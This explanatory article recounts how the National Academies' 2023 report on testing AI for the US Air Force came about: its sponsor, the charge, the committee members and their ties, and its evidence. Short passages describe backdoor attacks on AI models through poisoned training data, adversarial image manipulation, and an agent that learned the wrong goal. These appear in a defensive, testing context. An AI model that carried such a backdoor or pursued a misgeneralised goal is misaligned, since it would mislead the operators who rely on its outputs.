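# How the National Academies' 2023 report on testing AI for the US Air Force came about: sponsor, charge, committee and evidence

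## What is the report, and why did the Air Force ask for it?

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* is a report on how the US Department of the Air Force tests systems that depend on artificial intelligence (AI), and what the department would have to change to test them well. The department includes both the Air Force and the Space Force. A committee of outside experts wrote the report at the request of the Air Force, which paid for it. The committee first met in April 2022, and the report came out in September 2023. Test and evaluation means trying out a system and judging from the results whether it does what it should, safely and reliably. A system is "AI-enabled" if at least one of its functions depends on AI. A program that picks out vehicles in drone video is one example.

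The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private, nonprofit institutions that advise the country on technical questions. Congress established the National Academy of Sciences in 1863, and the academies of engineering and medicine followed in 1964 and 1970. The Air Force Studies Board, which ran this study, had eighteen members in 2023, from universities, national laboratories and companies such as Boeing.

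In a consensus study, the Academies appoint a committee to answer a written charge, called the statement of task, and the committee sets out the findings and recommendations on which its members agree. Outside reviewers criticise the draft in confidence, and the published report represents the position of the National Academies. This study also produced workshop proceedings, which carry much less weight because they record what individual speakers said and nobody else endorses it. The plainest statement of what the Air Force's testers lacked comes from the workshop, so it does not have the Academies' endorsement.

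### Two kinds of testing, and the Air Force Test Center

The Air Force has traditionally divided testing into two phases. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing and building a system, and checks whether the system meets its technical specifications and contract terms. For aircraft, the basic concern at this stage is safety of flight. In operational testing, representative crews use the system in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange, to see whether they can accomplish the mission with it.

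The National Academies describe a traditional process in which developmental and operational testing do not overlap. A system that fails its developmental test goes back to the engineers, and one that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both goes into service. Once an ordinary unit can use it effectively, the Air Force declares an initial operating capability. Full operational capability may come several years later, when the system has shown that it can perform all its missions, and development and testing then end.

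The Air Force set up the Air Force Test Center in 1951 to put the testing of aircraft, missiles and other systems under one organization. At the time, the number and types of aircraft were growing, and accident rates were unacceptable. Today the center does developmental testing and some of the follow-on testing after a system enters service. It consists of an engineering complex at Arnold Air Force Base, the Test Pilot School and the 412th Test Wing at Edwards, and the 96th Test Wing at Eglin, in Florida. The 412th does most of what outsiders picture as flight testing, with over 1,900 test missions a year. The 96th tests the weapons that aircraft carry, navigation and guidance systems, special operations equipment, and the command and intelligence systems that link a force. Much of what makes up these command and intelligence systems is software, and AI tends to be used in software first.

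### Who asked, and who paid

The Academies describe the study's backers in several ways. According to the preface, the 96th Test Wing and Air Force Materiel Command requested the study. According to the copyright page, which gives an award number but not the amount, the Department of the Air Force supported the work under a contract with the National Academy of Sciences. The press release of 7 September, *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023), names the US Department of Defense as the sponsor. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the proceedings of the committee's June 2022 workshop, lists the U.S. Air Force.

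These descriptions are compatible because the 96th Test Wing is part of the Air Force Test Center, which is part of Air Force Materiel Command, which belongs to the Department of the Air Force, within the Department of Defense. Most likely, the request began among the testers and their parent command, the Department of the Air Force contracted for the work, and the press office used the broadest name available. Leaders of the Test Center gave the sponsor's remarks at the kickoff meeting, which supports this reading.

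The Test Center was therefore asking outsiders to assess its own technical capabilities and capacity to test AI-enabled systems under operational conditions and against realistic threats. The statement of task divided this charge into three tasks. The contract did not give the Air Force control over the conclusions, and the committee and the Academies are responsible for the text.

The reason for this wing's involvement is less clear, though it was becoming the department's centre for testing AI. In 2022 the commander of its operations group also became chief of AI test and operations for the department's chief data and AI office, and the committee regarded the holder of that post as one of the report's main beneficiaries. The same year, a proving ground for autonomy, data and AI experiments opened at Eglin. Both happened in the year the study began, so they are better evidence of the wing's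 growing role than of the reason for the request.

### The sponsor's own account

The Air Force's reasons are thinly documented. The preface, introduction and workshop proceedings contain no statement from 2021 or 2022 in which the sponsor explains why it wanted the study. The summary instead gives the committee's own description, which is that the department's leaders, in making the request, recognised both the opportunities and the challenges of bringing in AI "at speed and at scale". The committee added that adoption had so far been slow and that it expected demand to rise sharply.

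Eileen Bjorkman, the Test Center's executive director, gave the last talk at the June 2022 workshop, and it is the closest thing to testimony from the side that requested the report. Bjorkman said that there was no enterprise-level infrastructure for testing autonomous systems, meaning one that different organizations could share, and that the Defense Department had no such infrastructure for software testing that would support AI testing. The Test Center was then working out what it would need. Bjorkman wanted instruments, data collection and storage, and support on the test ranges. Bjorkman also said that operators had to be able to contain a system that began to behave unexpectedly, and that testers had to be involved early enough to build a test strategy into the design.

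Money alone would not fix part of the shortage. Bjorkman pointed out that nobody can test a self-driving car by driving every road 100 times, and the Test Center often could not collect anywhere near enough data from live tests. That pushed its testers towards simulation, which needs its own infrastructure. The briefing ended with a seven-year funding roadmap for autonomy and AI programs.

Bjorkman gave the briefing about two months after the study started, and the National Academies do not record any remark linking these needs to the request, so the briefing is limited evidence of why the Air Force asked for the study. It does show that the organization being examined believed it lacked the means to do the job. An outside assessment would be useful to anyone defending a seven-year investment plan, but that motive is an inference. The motives discussed next are also inferences, based on the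 Air Force's situation.

### Why aircraft testing does not carry over to AI

The committee thought the Air Force already had a foundation to build on, because the basic principles of systems engineering apply to AI as they do to everything else the department has fielded. It also considered some kinds of AI harder to test than others. A route-planning algorithm is straightforward to prove correct, but a neural network that detects targets has a very different structure and different weaknesses. The hardest case is a system in which pilot and machine have to work through a task together.

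The traditional routine takes for granted that crews will use the same airframe the testers passed, in conditions much like those of the test. Software that learns from data undermines both parts of that assumption. An image-recognition model learns from examples how to tell one vehicle from another, and a tester usually cannot read off the rules it has learned. How well it works depends on whether those examples resemble what it later encounters. The National Academies treat it as certain that a deployed model will encounter conditions its training data did not cover and will behave in ways nobody anticipated. Their simple example is a model that mislabels an object that was not in its training data. That mistake becomes serious when somebody uses the label to decide on a target.

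The usual remedy is to collect data from the new conditions, retrain the model on that data and redeploy it. But the retrained model may be worse at something the old one did well. Testers therefore have to check it under both the old and new conditions, and repeat the process whenever conditions change again.

This cycle is hard to divide into separate phases of developmental and operational testing. Developers need evidence from operations to continue their work, and testers need to keep testing after the system is in service, so testing is never declared complete. The aircraft also has to record its sensor data in a form that suits training and get the data back to wherever the training happens. Designers must provide for that in the requirements, long before a tester sees the finished system.

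It is not obvious what requirements a tester should hold an AI model to, because its results are often statistical and its performance can shift as it takes in more data. The committee called this a fundamental and persistent challenge. An enemy can also attack the model itself, for instance by altering an image so that the model misclassifies it, and testers of conventional hardware have no ready-made procedure for that.

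In the report's summary, the committee's list of differences includes fielded systems that change continually because they keep learning, but this was probably not yet common in practice. At the workshop, Chad Bieber of the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) said that the models his group received did not change once they were in use. This suggests that the immediate problem in 2022 was a steady supply of new versions, each needing a test, more than systems that altered themselves during use, though both are reasons for continuous testing.

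### Little AI in service, and no common way to test it

When the study began, the Air Force had few AI-enabled systems in regular service and many more in research. The National Academies' report reproduces a count from *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. As of April 2021, the Department of the Air Force had 80 AI projects, 74 funded from research and development budgets and 6 from procurement budgets. The Army had 232 projects and the Navy 215. These figures are minimums because the Defense Department inventory behind them left out classified projects and those funded with operations and maintenance money.

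The committee's interviews with Air Force test leaders supported this. To its knowledge, no major acquisition program in the department had taken modern AI beyond prototypes and demonstrations, although classified programs might have. In one demonstration in 2020, an algorithm ran the sensors and navigation of a U-2 spy plane on a training flight while the pilot flew the plane. In another, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a simulated contest. But each project devised its own tests and set its own standards. That can work for a demonstration, but it would not work for dozens of programs arriving at the Test Center together, and the Air Force probably requested the report to have methods ready before they did.

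The Defense Department had already had to work without such methods. In April 2017 it launched Project Maven, its first program to put machine learning into use at scale, beginning with software to find and track objects in drone video. The first team members had no experience of testing AI and relied on outside laboratories and companies. There was no department-wide "playbook", and the Pentagon's operational-test office had no standard template, because no other project had tried to field AI on that scale. So the team borrowed methods from industry and universities. It tested models on data the vendors had never seen, and its measures included precision (how many of a model's detections are right) and recall (how many of the real objects it finds). There were no formal performance requirements, so the team and its military users decided together whether a model was good enough.

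Improvising caused trouble in 2019 and 2020, when a vendor delivered an update to a model already in use and the update scored worse than the version it was meant to replace. Every earlier update had improved on the last, and users needed this one at once. The team could not tell whether the model or the test was at fault. It chose to wait, and eventually discovered that the tests were right and the update was bad. The vendor had lost several key data scientists, and their replacements knew the model less well and had not tested the update enough. The committee concluded from this that the government needs its own testers, or disinterested outside ones, to check what a vendor reports. The account is probably not detached, since the committee included Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had used Maven's lessons to set up a test directorate at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

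By the time the committee met, the case for a different kind of testing also had official backing. The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress, published its final report in March 2021. The commission judged that traditional testing was inefficient at showing that AI systems would perform as intended alongside people and other machines, and it called for "an entirely new type" of test and evaluation. It recommended that all the military services test continuously, from the writing of requirements through development, deployment, training and maintenance, and monitor systems as they run. The committee endorsed this. The commission may well have helped to prompt the Air Force's request, since its recommendation applied to every service and came about a year before the kickoff, but the evidence for this is circumstantial.

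The Air Force could not simply take its methods from the Pentagon either. According to the National Academies report, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had issued no templates or best practices for testing AI as of December 2022. One of its officials told the committee that the department was "not where we need to be", even on machine learning. The CDAO was publishing its own playbooks, and the committee advised the Air Force to consider using them until formal guidance arrived.

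The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) now covers developmental testing. It starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and it leaves generative AI largely to later releases. For operational testing, the department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect on 9 December 2024. It partly fills the gap that the committee found, but it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In July 2026 the manual was still listed, without amendments, in *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called.

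## What was the committee asked to do, and how did it read the charge?

The statement of task is under 150 words long. In it the National Academies undertook to appoint a committee that would hold a workshop lasting several days and carry out a consensus study of the Air Force Test Center's "technical capabilities and capacity" to test AI-enabled systems under operational conditions and against realistic threats. Three numbered tasks followed:

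1. Evaluate the testing methods that the Department of the Air Force now uses, and contrast them with those of commercial industry.
2. Consider examples of "AI corruption" under operational conditions and in malicious cyberattacks.
3. Recommend promising areas of science and technology for detecting AI corruption and reducing its effects.

The committee addressed the comparison with industry mainly in chapters 3 and 4 of its report, corruption in chapter 5, and science and technology in chapter 6. The National Academies explain that the answers overlapped too much for the committee to confine any question to its own chapter. Examples of corruption, for instance, also came up as research topics and as weaknesses in the Air Force's current testing.

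The only recommendations the charge required were for areas of science and technology. The report has 18 recommendations, three of them in chapter 6. Most of the other 15 concern how the department organizes, trains, buys and tests.

### The Test Center's capacity

The main sentence of the charge is about the Test Center, but none of the numbered tasks mentions it. The committee also concluded little about it. None of the report's 15 numbered findings mentions the center, though one recommendation proposes putting the core training in AI testing there.

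The committee's conclusions concern the department as a whole. According to the National Academies, the department lacked a common way to test AI, had not built the digital infrastructure for it, and had not budgeted the necessary money. Blatt put it most bluntly in the press release, saying that the department lacks the capacity to support AI development and testing. That statement covers the Test Center by implication, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many AI-enabled systems the center could test in a year.

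Part of the reason is a lack of data. The National Academies report describes a study by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) of whether the Defense Department had the resources to test AI. The study's main conclusion was that no evidence-based analysis of the gaps existed. Several speakers also told the committee that the Air Force had no record of how many of its people had AI skills, so the committee recommended a survey.

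Testers gave the more specific evidence. According to the National Academies, Marshall Kendrick said at the June 2022 workshop that the 45th Test Squadron was only getting started with AI. He also said that a test organization funded by fees struggles to prepare for future work, because it needs a contract before it can hire people or build anything. The commander of the 96th Test Wing's operations group made a similar point about Eglin, where customers pay for their tests. The committee put this in a footnote and asked Air Force leaders to address it.

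The phrase "under operational conditions" also made it hard to limit the charge to the Test Center, which mostly does developmental testing. A separate organization, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, is responsible for most operational testing and reports to the Air Force chief of staff. This is probably one reason the committee wrote about the department instead of the center.

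The shortage extended beyond the Air Force, and the committee thought the department was no further behind than most other government bodies. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon is similarly unable to verify independently what AI vendors deliver, although a memorandum has ordered standardized testing methods.

### The comparison with industry

The committee chose self-driving cars as its commercial case study, where AI already runs inside a safety-critical machine. It found that companies experienced with AI treat building models as a kind of manufacturing. They invest early in organizing their data and keep checking and improving models with a fleet of vehicles and large simulations. The committee also found that the Air Force's investment in computing and simulation was ad hoc, and that its programs wrote requirements without considering how anyone would test them.

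The committee then imagined an AI capability going through the Air Force's existing process. It assumed that the data was already collected and labelled, that the requirements were reasonable, and that the test organizations had all the equipment they needed. Even with these generous assumptions, the process failed at the end, because the testers would hand the certified capability to an operational unit that had no trained staff or equipment to monitor, retrain or re-certify the model.

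This is a thought experiment, but it is the report's best argument for looking beyond the Test Center, because the testers in it do their part and the Air Force still cannot keep the model working.

Copying industry would not fix this either. Casterline, the committee's co-chair, told Federal News Network that commercial companies often send all their data to a central cloud, which military units in remote places may be unable to do. Military equipment also has tight limits on size, weight and power.

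### What "AI corruption" means

The committee found no standard definition of AI corruption, although two of its three tasks depended on the term. At the workshop, Nathan VanHoudnos of the Software Engineering Institute defined it as a decrease in a quality attribute of an AI system. A quality attribute is a property that users care about, such as accuracy or reliability.

Olivia Brown of MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave the workshop a natural and an adversarial example of how AI systems fail. In the natural example, a model that learned to recognise chairs from pictures of upright ones may perform much worse when a chair has tipped over. In the adversarial example, somebody deliberately alters an image's pixels so that the model misclassifies it. Both count as corruption under VanHoudnos's definition, which depends only on the loss of quality, not its cause.

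The committee's own definition is longer. The National Academies define corruption as deliberate or unintentional manipulation of an AI-enabled system's data, hardware or software that has at least one of these effects:

- the system gives missing, inaccurate or misleading results;
- people can no longer use the system, or can use it less well;
- the system exposes hidden information that went into its training or configuration.

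The last item includes attacks that don't affect a model's accuracy. For example, an attacker might send a model many inputs and infer from its responses what some of the training data contained. The model would still work, but it would have lost its secrecy, which the committee also treats as a quality attribute.

Brown's tipped-over chair doesn't fit this wording well, because nobody has manipulated the system, even by accident. The committee evidently meant to include such cases, since it lists heavy rain or fog distorting a sensor's input as a source of corruption. VanHoudnos's version is simpler and covers such cases better, but the committee's is more useful to a tester who needs a list of things to check.

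The committee thought that traditional threats, such as software flaws and insiders, often matter more than exotic attacks on AI. It found that research on such attacks usually assumes the attacker has unimpeded access to the model, which is unlikely when a deployed system has ordinary protections. The committee therefore treated conventional cybersecurity as the first line of defence.

Testing cannot catch everything, though. In a backdoor attack, an enemy poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves only when its input contains a chosen trigger, and testers cannot try every possible trigger. The committee proposed monitors that track a model's performance while it runs. Testers would simulate a backdoor attack and check that the monitor detects it.

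### What the charge left out

The statement of task does not mention requirements, purchasing, training or the people who operate AI-enabled systems. It does not define AI either.

The gap over requirements came up on the second day of the workshop. Requirements are the written statements of what a system must do, and testers judge the system against them. Committee member David Rosenblum observed that many speakers had made it seem hard to discuss testing separately from requirements. He asked how far the committee would concern itself with requirements, given such a narrow statement of task. The members discussed the question and thought they could not avoid requirements.

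The committee did discuss requirements at length, in Chapter 4. One warning there dates from the workshop's first day, when Thomas Longstaff, the other co-chair, worried that testers who held strictly to written requirements might reject a system that performed better than anyone expected. The same concern appears in a footnote of the final report. The committee also recommended linking AI purchases to existing military requirements where possible, as Project Maven had done, because the formal process for setting new ones is slow.

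The committee had to decide for itself what kinds of AI it was talking about. The National Academies set out three categories:

| Category | What it is | Examples | What testing involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element | One algorithm or body of knowledge inside a larger system | Route planner, target detector | Tests of the part by itself, including weaknesses peculiar to the algorithm |
| Independent system | One or more elements joined to other components to solve a well-defined problem | Project Maven, logistics software | Ordinary systems testing, complicated by several kinds of AI |
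| Joint cognitive system | People and machines that depend on each other to complete a task | Pilot and aircraft | Tests of the whole team, including how people and machine share the work |

The categories show why a single test procedure would not be enough. A pilot can only switch off or ignore a ground-avoidance function, so there is little interaction to test. In a joint cognitive system, pilot and machine may hand authority back and forth, and small mismatches between them are difficult to simulate. The committee added that a chatbot interface could make users wrongly expect a system to be a real teammate. But the report often uses only the term "AI", so readers must work out the category from context, which makes the categories less useful in the later chapters than they could have been.

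The committee excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Every system in its three categories performs a limited task, even if that task is difficult.

### How the scope grew

The committee says it meant to stay within the charge but could not. It began with a "healthy discussion" about scope, when the questions looked constrained and clearly bounded. As it investigated, it found that they involved the department's bureaucracy as much as the technology. The National Academies add that the questions about testing could not be separated from how the department acquires AI-based systems in general. Casterline told Federal News Network that the original questions were "fairly narrow", but that testing turned out to affect so many parts of the department that many of those parts would have to change.

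The committee went furthest beyond its numbered tasks when it proposed a senior "champion" for AI testing. The champion would be a general or senior civilian executive who reports to the Secretary of the Air Force and has the authority and money to make changes across the Air Force and Space Force. The department already had a chief of AI test and operations, but the committee found that nobody below the Secretary and the two service chiefs had enough authority. The champion would be responsible for many things, including a governance structure, standard contract options and oversight of "red teams" that act as attackers. The committee left open the post's title, where in the department it should sit, and whether each service should have its own.

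As a precedent, the committee cited a 2015 Academies study of experimentation in the Air Force. That study also called for one responsible person, and General Mark Welsh, then chief of staff, gave the job to General Ellen Pawlikowski. The committee considered the result a great success. Two facts weaken the example. Welsh had set up the new bodies before the 2015 study ended, so they are not simply a result of its advice. Pawlikowski also chaired the Air Force Studies Board when it published the 2023 report, according to the National Academies' list of board members.

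One could reasonably object that the Air Force asked about methods, corruption and technology, not about who should be in charge, and that the committee's work on leadership, culture and careers left less effort for the Test Center. The report is thinnest on the center's capacity.

The committee replies that narrow answers would have been useless, because better methods at the Test Center will not put reliable AI into service if programs write untestable requirements and operational units cannot maintain a model. The wording of the charge partly supports a broad reading, since "capacity" can reasonably include money, staff and authority as well as equipment. The Academies' outside reviewers also check whether a draft responds to its charge, but their comments are confidential, so readers cannot tell whether any reviewer objected.

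On balance, the committee had good reason to consider requirements and what happens after a system enters service. Its case for the champion is less complete. The committee showed that the existing chief lacked authority, but giving that chief more authority was another possible solution, and the report does not compare the two at length. The wider reading of the charge would also be easier to defend if the committee had first given a fuller answer about the Test Center.

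### The five technology areas

On the last day of the workshop, Rosenblum also raised a worry about the task on science and technology, because AI was changing so quickly that the committee's recommendations might be outdated in a year or two. Longstaff answered that the committee could point to general trends instead of specific advances.

That is roughly what it did. The National Academies name five areas:

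- **Trustworthy AI:** systems whose performance people can predict, understand and rely on, including under attack.
- **Foundation models:** very large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers can adapt to many uses.
- **Informed machine learning:** models that build in existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics, as well as learning from data.
- **AI-based data generators:** programs that produce artificial images, text or other data, which testers can use when real data are scarce.
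- **AI gaming for complex decision-making:** methods from programs that play games such as Go and StarCraft, applied to planning and command.

The formal recommendation adds a foundational understanding of AI, meaning theory that could help predict how a model will behave in untested conditions.

The list only partly answers the question. The Air Force wanted technology that would help detect and reduce corruption. Trustworthy AI and informed machine learning fit that description, and data generators could help testers find failures. But foundation models and gaming AI are on the list largely because the Air Force may use them and would then have to test them. Chapter 5 has a more direct answer: cleaning training data, measuring a model's uncertainty, and proving that a model can withstand certain attacks.

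Rosenblum was right about the details. The committee expected new examples of one technique to appear before its report was published. It also described models that combine text with images and other data as just becoming available, and they are now common.

The broad areas have stayed more relevant. Trustworthy AI is still an unsolved problem. The New Lines Institute (2026) argues that the most capable forms of machine learning will not match aircraft or nuclear technology as engineering achievements until they meet the standards for safety-critical systems.

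The committee warned in general that models fail when conditions change, but it did not make learning the wrong goal one of its areas. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes an agent with this problem. It trained on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, and it reached the coin every time. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went right, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

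Longstaff's approach therefore mostly worked. An area as broad as trustworthy AI could hardly go out of date in three years, but it is also too broad to help the Air Force much in choosing which research to pay for.

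## Who sat on the committee, and what did they know?

The National Academies appointed 14 people to carry out this charge. Five were professors, and two worked at research institutes attached to universities. The rest were retired military officers or came from technology companies, a weapons contractor, a national laboratory and private consulting.

| Field | Member | Post during the study | Relevant background |
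|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and computer vision | May Casterline (co-chair) | Image scientist, Nvidia | Applies machine learning to satellite and aerial images |
| Machine learning and computer vision | Rama Chellappa | Professor, Johns Hopkins University | Computer vision and pattern recognition; member of the National Academy of Engineering |
| Machine learning and computer vision | Trevor Darrell (left December 2022) | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Computer vision |
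| Machine learning and computer vision | Rebecca Willett | Professor of statistics and computer science, University of Chicago | Machine learning and signal processing |
| Mathematics and data science | Tamara Kolda | Independent consultant, MathSci.ai | Algorithms for large datasets; member of the National Academy of Engineering |
| Mathematics and data science | Melvin Greer | Chief data scientist for the Americas, Intel | Data systems for government and business; adviser to the FBI |
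| Software testing | David Rosenblum | Head of computer science, George Mason University | Methods for testing software |
| Cybersecurity | Thomas Longstaff (co-chair) | Chief technology officer, Software Engineering Institute, Carnegie Mellon University | 15 years in the institute's computer-security division |
| Robotics and human-machine interaction | Robin Murphy | Professor, Texas A&M University | Rescue robots |
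| Military testing and command | Craig Baker | President, Baker Development Group | Retired brigadier general and test pilot |
| Military testing and command | Jack Shanahan | Retired lieutenant general | Led Project Maven; first director of the Joint AI Center |
| Defense laboratories and contractors | Robert Bond | Principal staff, MIT Lincoln Laboratory | The laboratory's former chief technology officer; led its AI work from 2015 |
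| Defense laboratories and contractors | Nandi Leslie (left December 2022) | Raytheon Technologies | Employer is a large weapons contractor |
| Defense laboratories and contractors | Humberto Silva (left December 2022) | Sandia National Laboratories | Employer is a nuclear weapons laboratory |

Several members had worked on problems similar to those in testing AI. According to the National Academies, Rosenblum's research includes regression testing, or checking that a new version of a program has not broken anything that worked in the old version. Retraining a model can cause the same problem. Murphy had taken robots to more than 30 disasters, including the World Trade Center and Fukushima, so she had seen people and machines work together in places nobody had prepared for them. Baker had been technical director of a test squadron. According to his biography, he created a process there that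 needed 60 percent fewer assets and people.

Members' questions at the June 2022 workshop give some idea of how they used this knowledge. Chellappa asked the testers about who labelled their data, and asked the Pentagon's CDAO how it would handle models that have to work in unfamiliar environments. Kolda asked whether anyone could audit an AI system's decisions after it went into service, and whether the system logged its inputs and outputs. Casterline asked an Air Force tester whether his requirements reflected the rigor that a CDAO official had just described. According to the National Academies' record, Shanahan raised the idea of a database of AI mishaps, and the CDAO's speaker replied that the office was setting one up.

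### Where the committee was strong and where it was thin

The charge called for people who understood machine learning, attacks on computer systems, and testing in the Air Force and industry. The committee was strongest in machine learning, particularly for images. That suited the Air Force's early projects, many of which involved finding objects in pictures or video. No member's biography lists language models as a field, which would have seemed a small gap in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out.

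The committee had only part of the expertise it needed on AI corruption. Longstaff had a long career in malware, insider threats and intrusion detection, but no member's biography gives attacks on machine-learning models as a main field. No member worked for a carmaker or a self-driving company either, so the committee had to call on outside speakers for its case study of self-driving cars. They included a founding member of Uber's self-driving group, whom the National Academies list among the briefers.

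The biggest gap in the committee's experience was the Air Force Test Center itself. Baker is the only member whose biography describes managing a military test squadron's work, and no biography mentions a post at the center. This helped keep the committee independent of the organization it was examining, but it also meant that members probably had little inside knowledge of the center's capacity.

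Baker and Shanahan had led large military organizations, but no committee member's biography describes a career in purchasing or personnel, which the recommendations also cover. No member came from the Space Force.

### The three who left

Darrell, Leslie and Silva served until December 2022, and the other 11 members finished the report. The National Academies give no reason for the departures. When the three left, the committee was moving from gathering evidence to writing, and its agenda for 6 December included settling writing assignments and discussing draft sections. The biographical appendix covers only the 11 who stayed.

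The remaining members could make up for some of the loss. Chellappa and Casterline also worked on images, and Kolda had spent 22 years at Sandia. Leslie, the only member from a company that builds weapons, was probably the hardest to replace, because such companies will develop many of the systems that the Test Center has to test. After December, the only members from large companies were Casterline and Greer, who both worked for chip makers.

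### How the National Academies choose members

According to the National Academy of Engineering, the Academies' staff and board members work out the statement of task (the charge) with the sponsor before they begin selecting committee members. The statement determines what expertise and range of perspectives the committee needs. Members serve as individual experts and do not represent their employers.

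The sponsor therefore influences the membership indirectly, by helping to set the committee's charge. The charge did not mention purchasing or personnel, which probably explains why the committee lacked specialists in those subjects.

Federal law also requires the Academies to publish the names and short biographies of the people they appoint or intend to appoint, give the public a chance to comment, and make their "best efforts" to avoid appointing anyone with a relevant conflict of interest. ORI's *Introduction to RCR*, a US government text on research conduct, reproduces these requirements, which date from 1997.

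Committee appointments are provisional at first. The public has 20 days to comment on a new committee or on members who join later, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. Members also fill in confidential forms about possible bias and conflicts of interest, and discuss them in closed session at the first meeting. The Academies then look into any problems, change the membership if necessary, and formally approve the committee. Screening continues until the study ends, according to the Academies' *Our Study Process* (2016).

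The National Academies treat bias separately from conflict of interest, which has more to do with money and current relationships. They expect members to have opinions, try to balance those opinions across the committee, and allow any member to publish a dissent.

The rules on conflicts have changed more than once. The Academies began a revision in 2017, after revelations that committee members had not disclosed their relationships with industry, according to Taylor, in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. Another policy followed in September 2021, seven months before the Air Force committee first met. POGO (2021), the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticised that policy in a letter to the Academies' president. The letter sets out the main rules:

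- A financial interest counts only if the committee's work could affect it "directly and predictably", and assets worth less than $15,000 do not count.
- Members must disclose relevant relationships from the previous five years, but a past relationship does not disqualify anyone.
- Research funding does not count if the funder awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on the research or its publication.

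Someone with a conflict of interest can serve on a committee if the Academies decide that the conflict is unavoidable and promptly disclose it to the public. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) discloses such conflicts for three members in an appendix. One was the medical director of a program owned by a food company, and another held shares in a weight-management company. The Academies wrote that they could not find anyone available with equivalent expertise and no conflict.

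### What the Air Force committee discussed and disclosed

The committee scheduled a discussion of its members' biases and conflicts of interest for both days of the kickoff. On 22 April 2022, Scott Weidman, a senior official of the Academies' engineering and physical sciences division, had 55 minutes for it, immediately before the Test Center's leaders spoke. The agenda in the published report lists the discussion as the only subject of a two-hour session on 25 April. But in the original agenda, that session was for both finishing the discussion and planning the study, so the discussion probably took less than two hours that day. Both sessions were closed, so outsiders do not know which ties the members raised.

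The published report does not include a conflict disclosure. Its five appendices contain the statement of task, the agendas, the biographies, a list of abbreviations and the workshop proceedings. The National Academies' project page has a heading for comments on the membership, with nothing under it. Since the Academies have to publish any conflict they accept, they most likely decided that no member had one. Their definition of a conflict is narrow enough that a member could have close ties to the Air Force and still not have one.

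### Members' ties to the sponsor

Bond had the most direct tie. He managed Lincoln Laboratory's part in the Air Force-MIT AI Accelerator, a research program that the Air Force Research Laboratory funds. The committee describes this program at some length in its report. It takes its introduction to the program from the program's own website, lists the projects in a table, and credits the mixed teams of researchers and service members with helping to bring new technology into use. It cites no outside evaluation of the program.

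The same chapter describes another Lincoln Laboratory project as instructive. The project was a prototype that produces radar-like weather maps for regions without radar, and the laboratory handed it to a software company for use in Air Force forecasting. The account relies on private correspondence with a member of the laboratory's staff. The biographies at the back list Bond's role in the Accelerator, but the passage on the program does not mention it.

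Willett helped direct a university center on machine learning for the Air Force Research Laboratory and had won an Air Force award for young researchers in 2010. Such funding may well fall under the exemption for merit-based research support. Shanahan retired from the Air Force in 2020 and Baker in July 2021, nine months before the kickoff. Both retirements fell within the five-year disclosure period, but past service would not have disqualified either of them. Chellappa also sat on the Air Force Studies Board, so his tie was more to the study's organizer than to its sponsor. Murphy had an Air Force medal for civilian service, a minor tie.

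Two members also had ties to chip makers. Casterline had joined Nvidia's federal team in 2017, and Greer's work at Intel included data systems for public-sector customers. Federal News Network reported that the committee wanted the Air Force to spend more on simulating how algorithms behave with new data. Simulation takes computing power, so chip makers could gain, though too indirectly to count under the Academies' rules.

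### Did the ties help or harm the study?

A good argument for appointing these people is that few others had the knowledge. Hardly anyone had put AI into military use by 2022, and doing so meant working with the military. Shanahan knew firsthand how Project Maven had tested its models, and Bond had spent years running defense research on AI. A committee without such members would have had fewer ties to the military, but it would also have depended more on what Air Force briefers chose to tell it.

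POGO objected that people may hope to renew an old relationship, or may identify with an organization that once paid them. It wanted ties from the previous ten years to disqualify members unless the Academies publicly justified an exception. Its main example is a 2021 Academies report on wasted drugs. At least half of that committee's 14 members had current or past financial ties to drug companies, which the report did not mention. The Air Force case is milder, because the members' biographies disclose most of the ties and the sponsor is a government department with no profits at stake.

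Another risk is that members defer to a colleague. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) warns of this when a sponsor's employee, especially a senior one, sits on one of the boards that oversee the Academies' work. The policy does not cover study committees, and none of the 14 members was an Air Force employee. Still, the other members could easily have deferred on Project Maven to the retired three-star general who had led it.

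The committee was critical of the Air Force overall, but the testers who requested the study could welcome this criticism because it strengthened their case for funds. If members' ties softened the committee's judgment, the effect is more likely to show in its accounts of particular programs. The passage on the Accelerator is the clearest candidate. A sentence there about Bond's role would have let readers judge whether it was affected.

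Shanahan has continued to criticise the Pentagon in public since the study. At the launch of a CNAS report on testing AI, he said the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs continuous updates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He also said nobody in the world tests better than the US military services. In his view, their methods work for software upgraded every couple of years, but AI may need updates within hours or days.

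Shanahan doubted that every update could go back to a central test facility during a war, and suggested that ordinary units might have their own qualified AI testers. That would take some work away from places like the Test Center, so someone protecting the study's sponsor would be unlikely to suggest it.

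## Whom did the committee hear, and how did the study reach publication?

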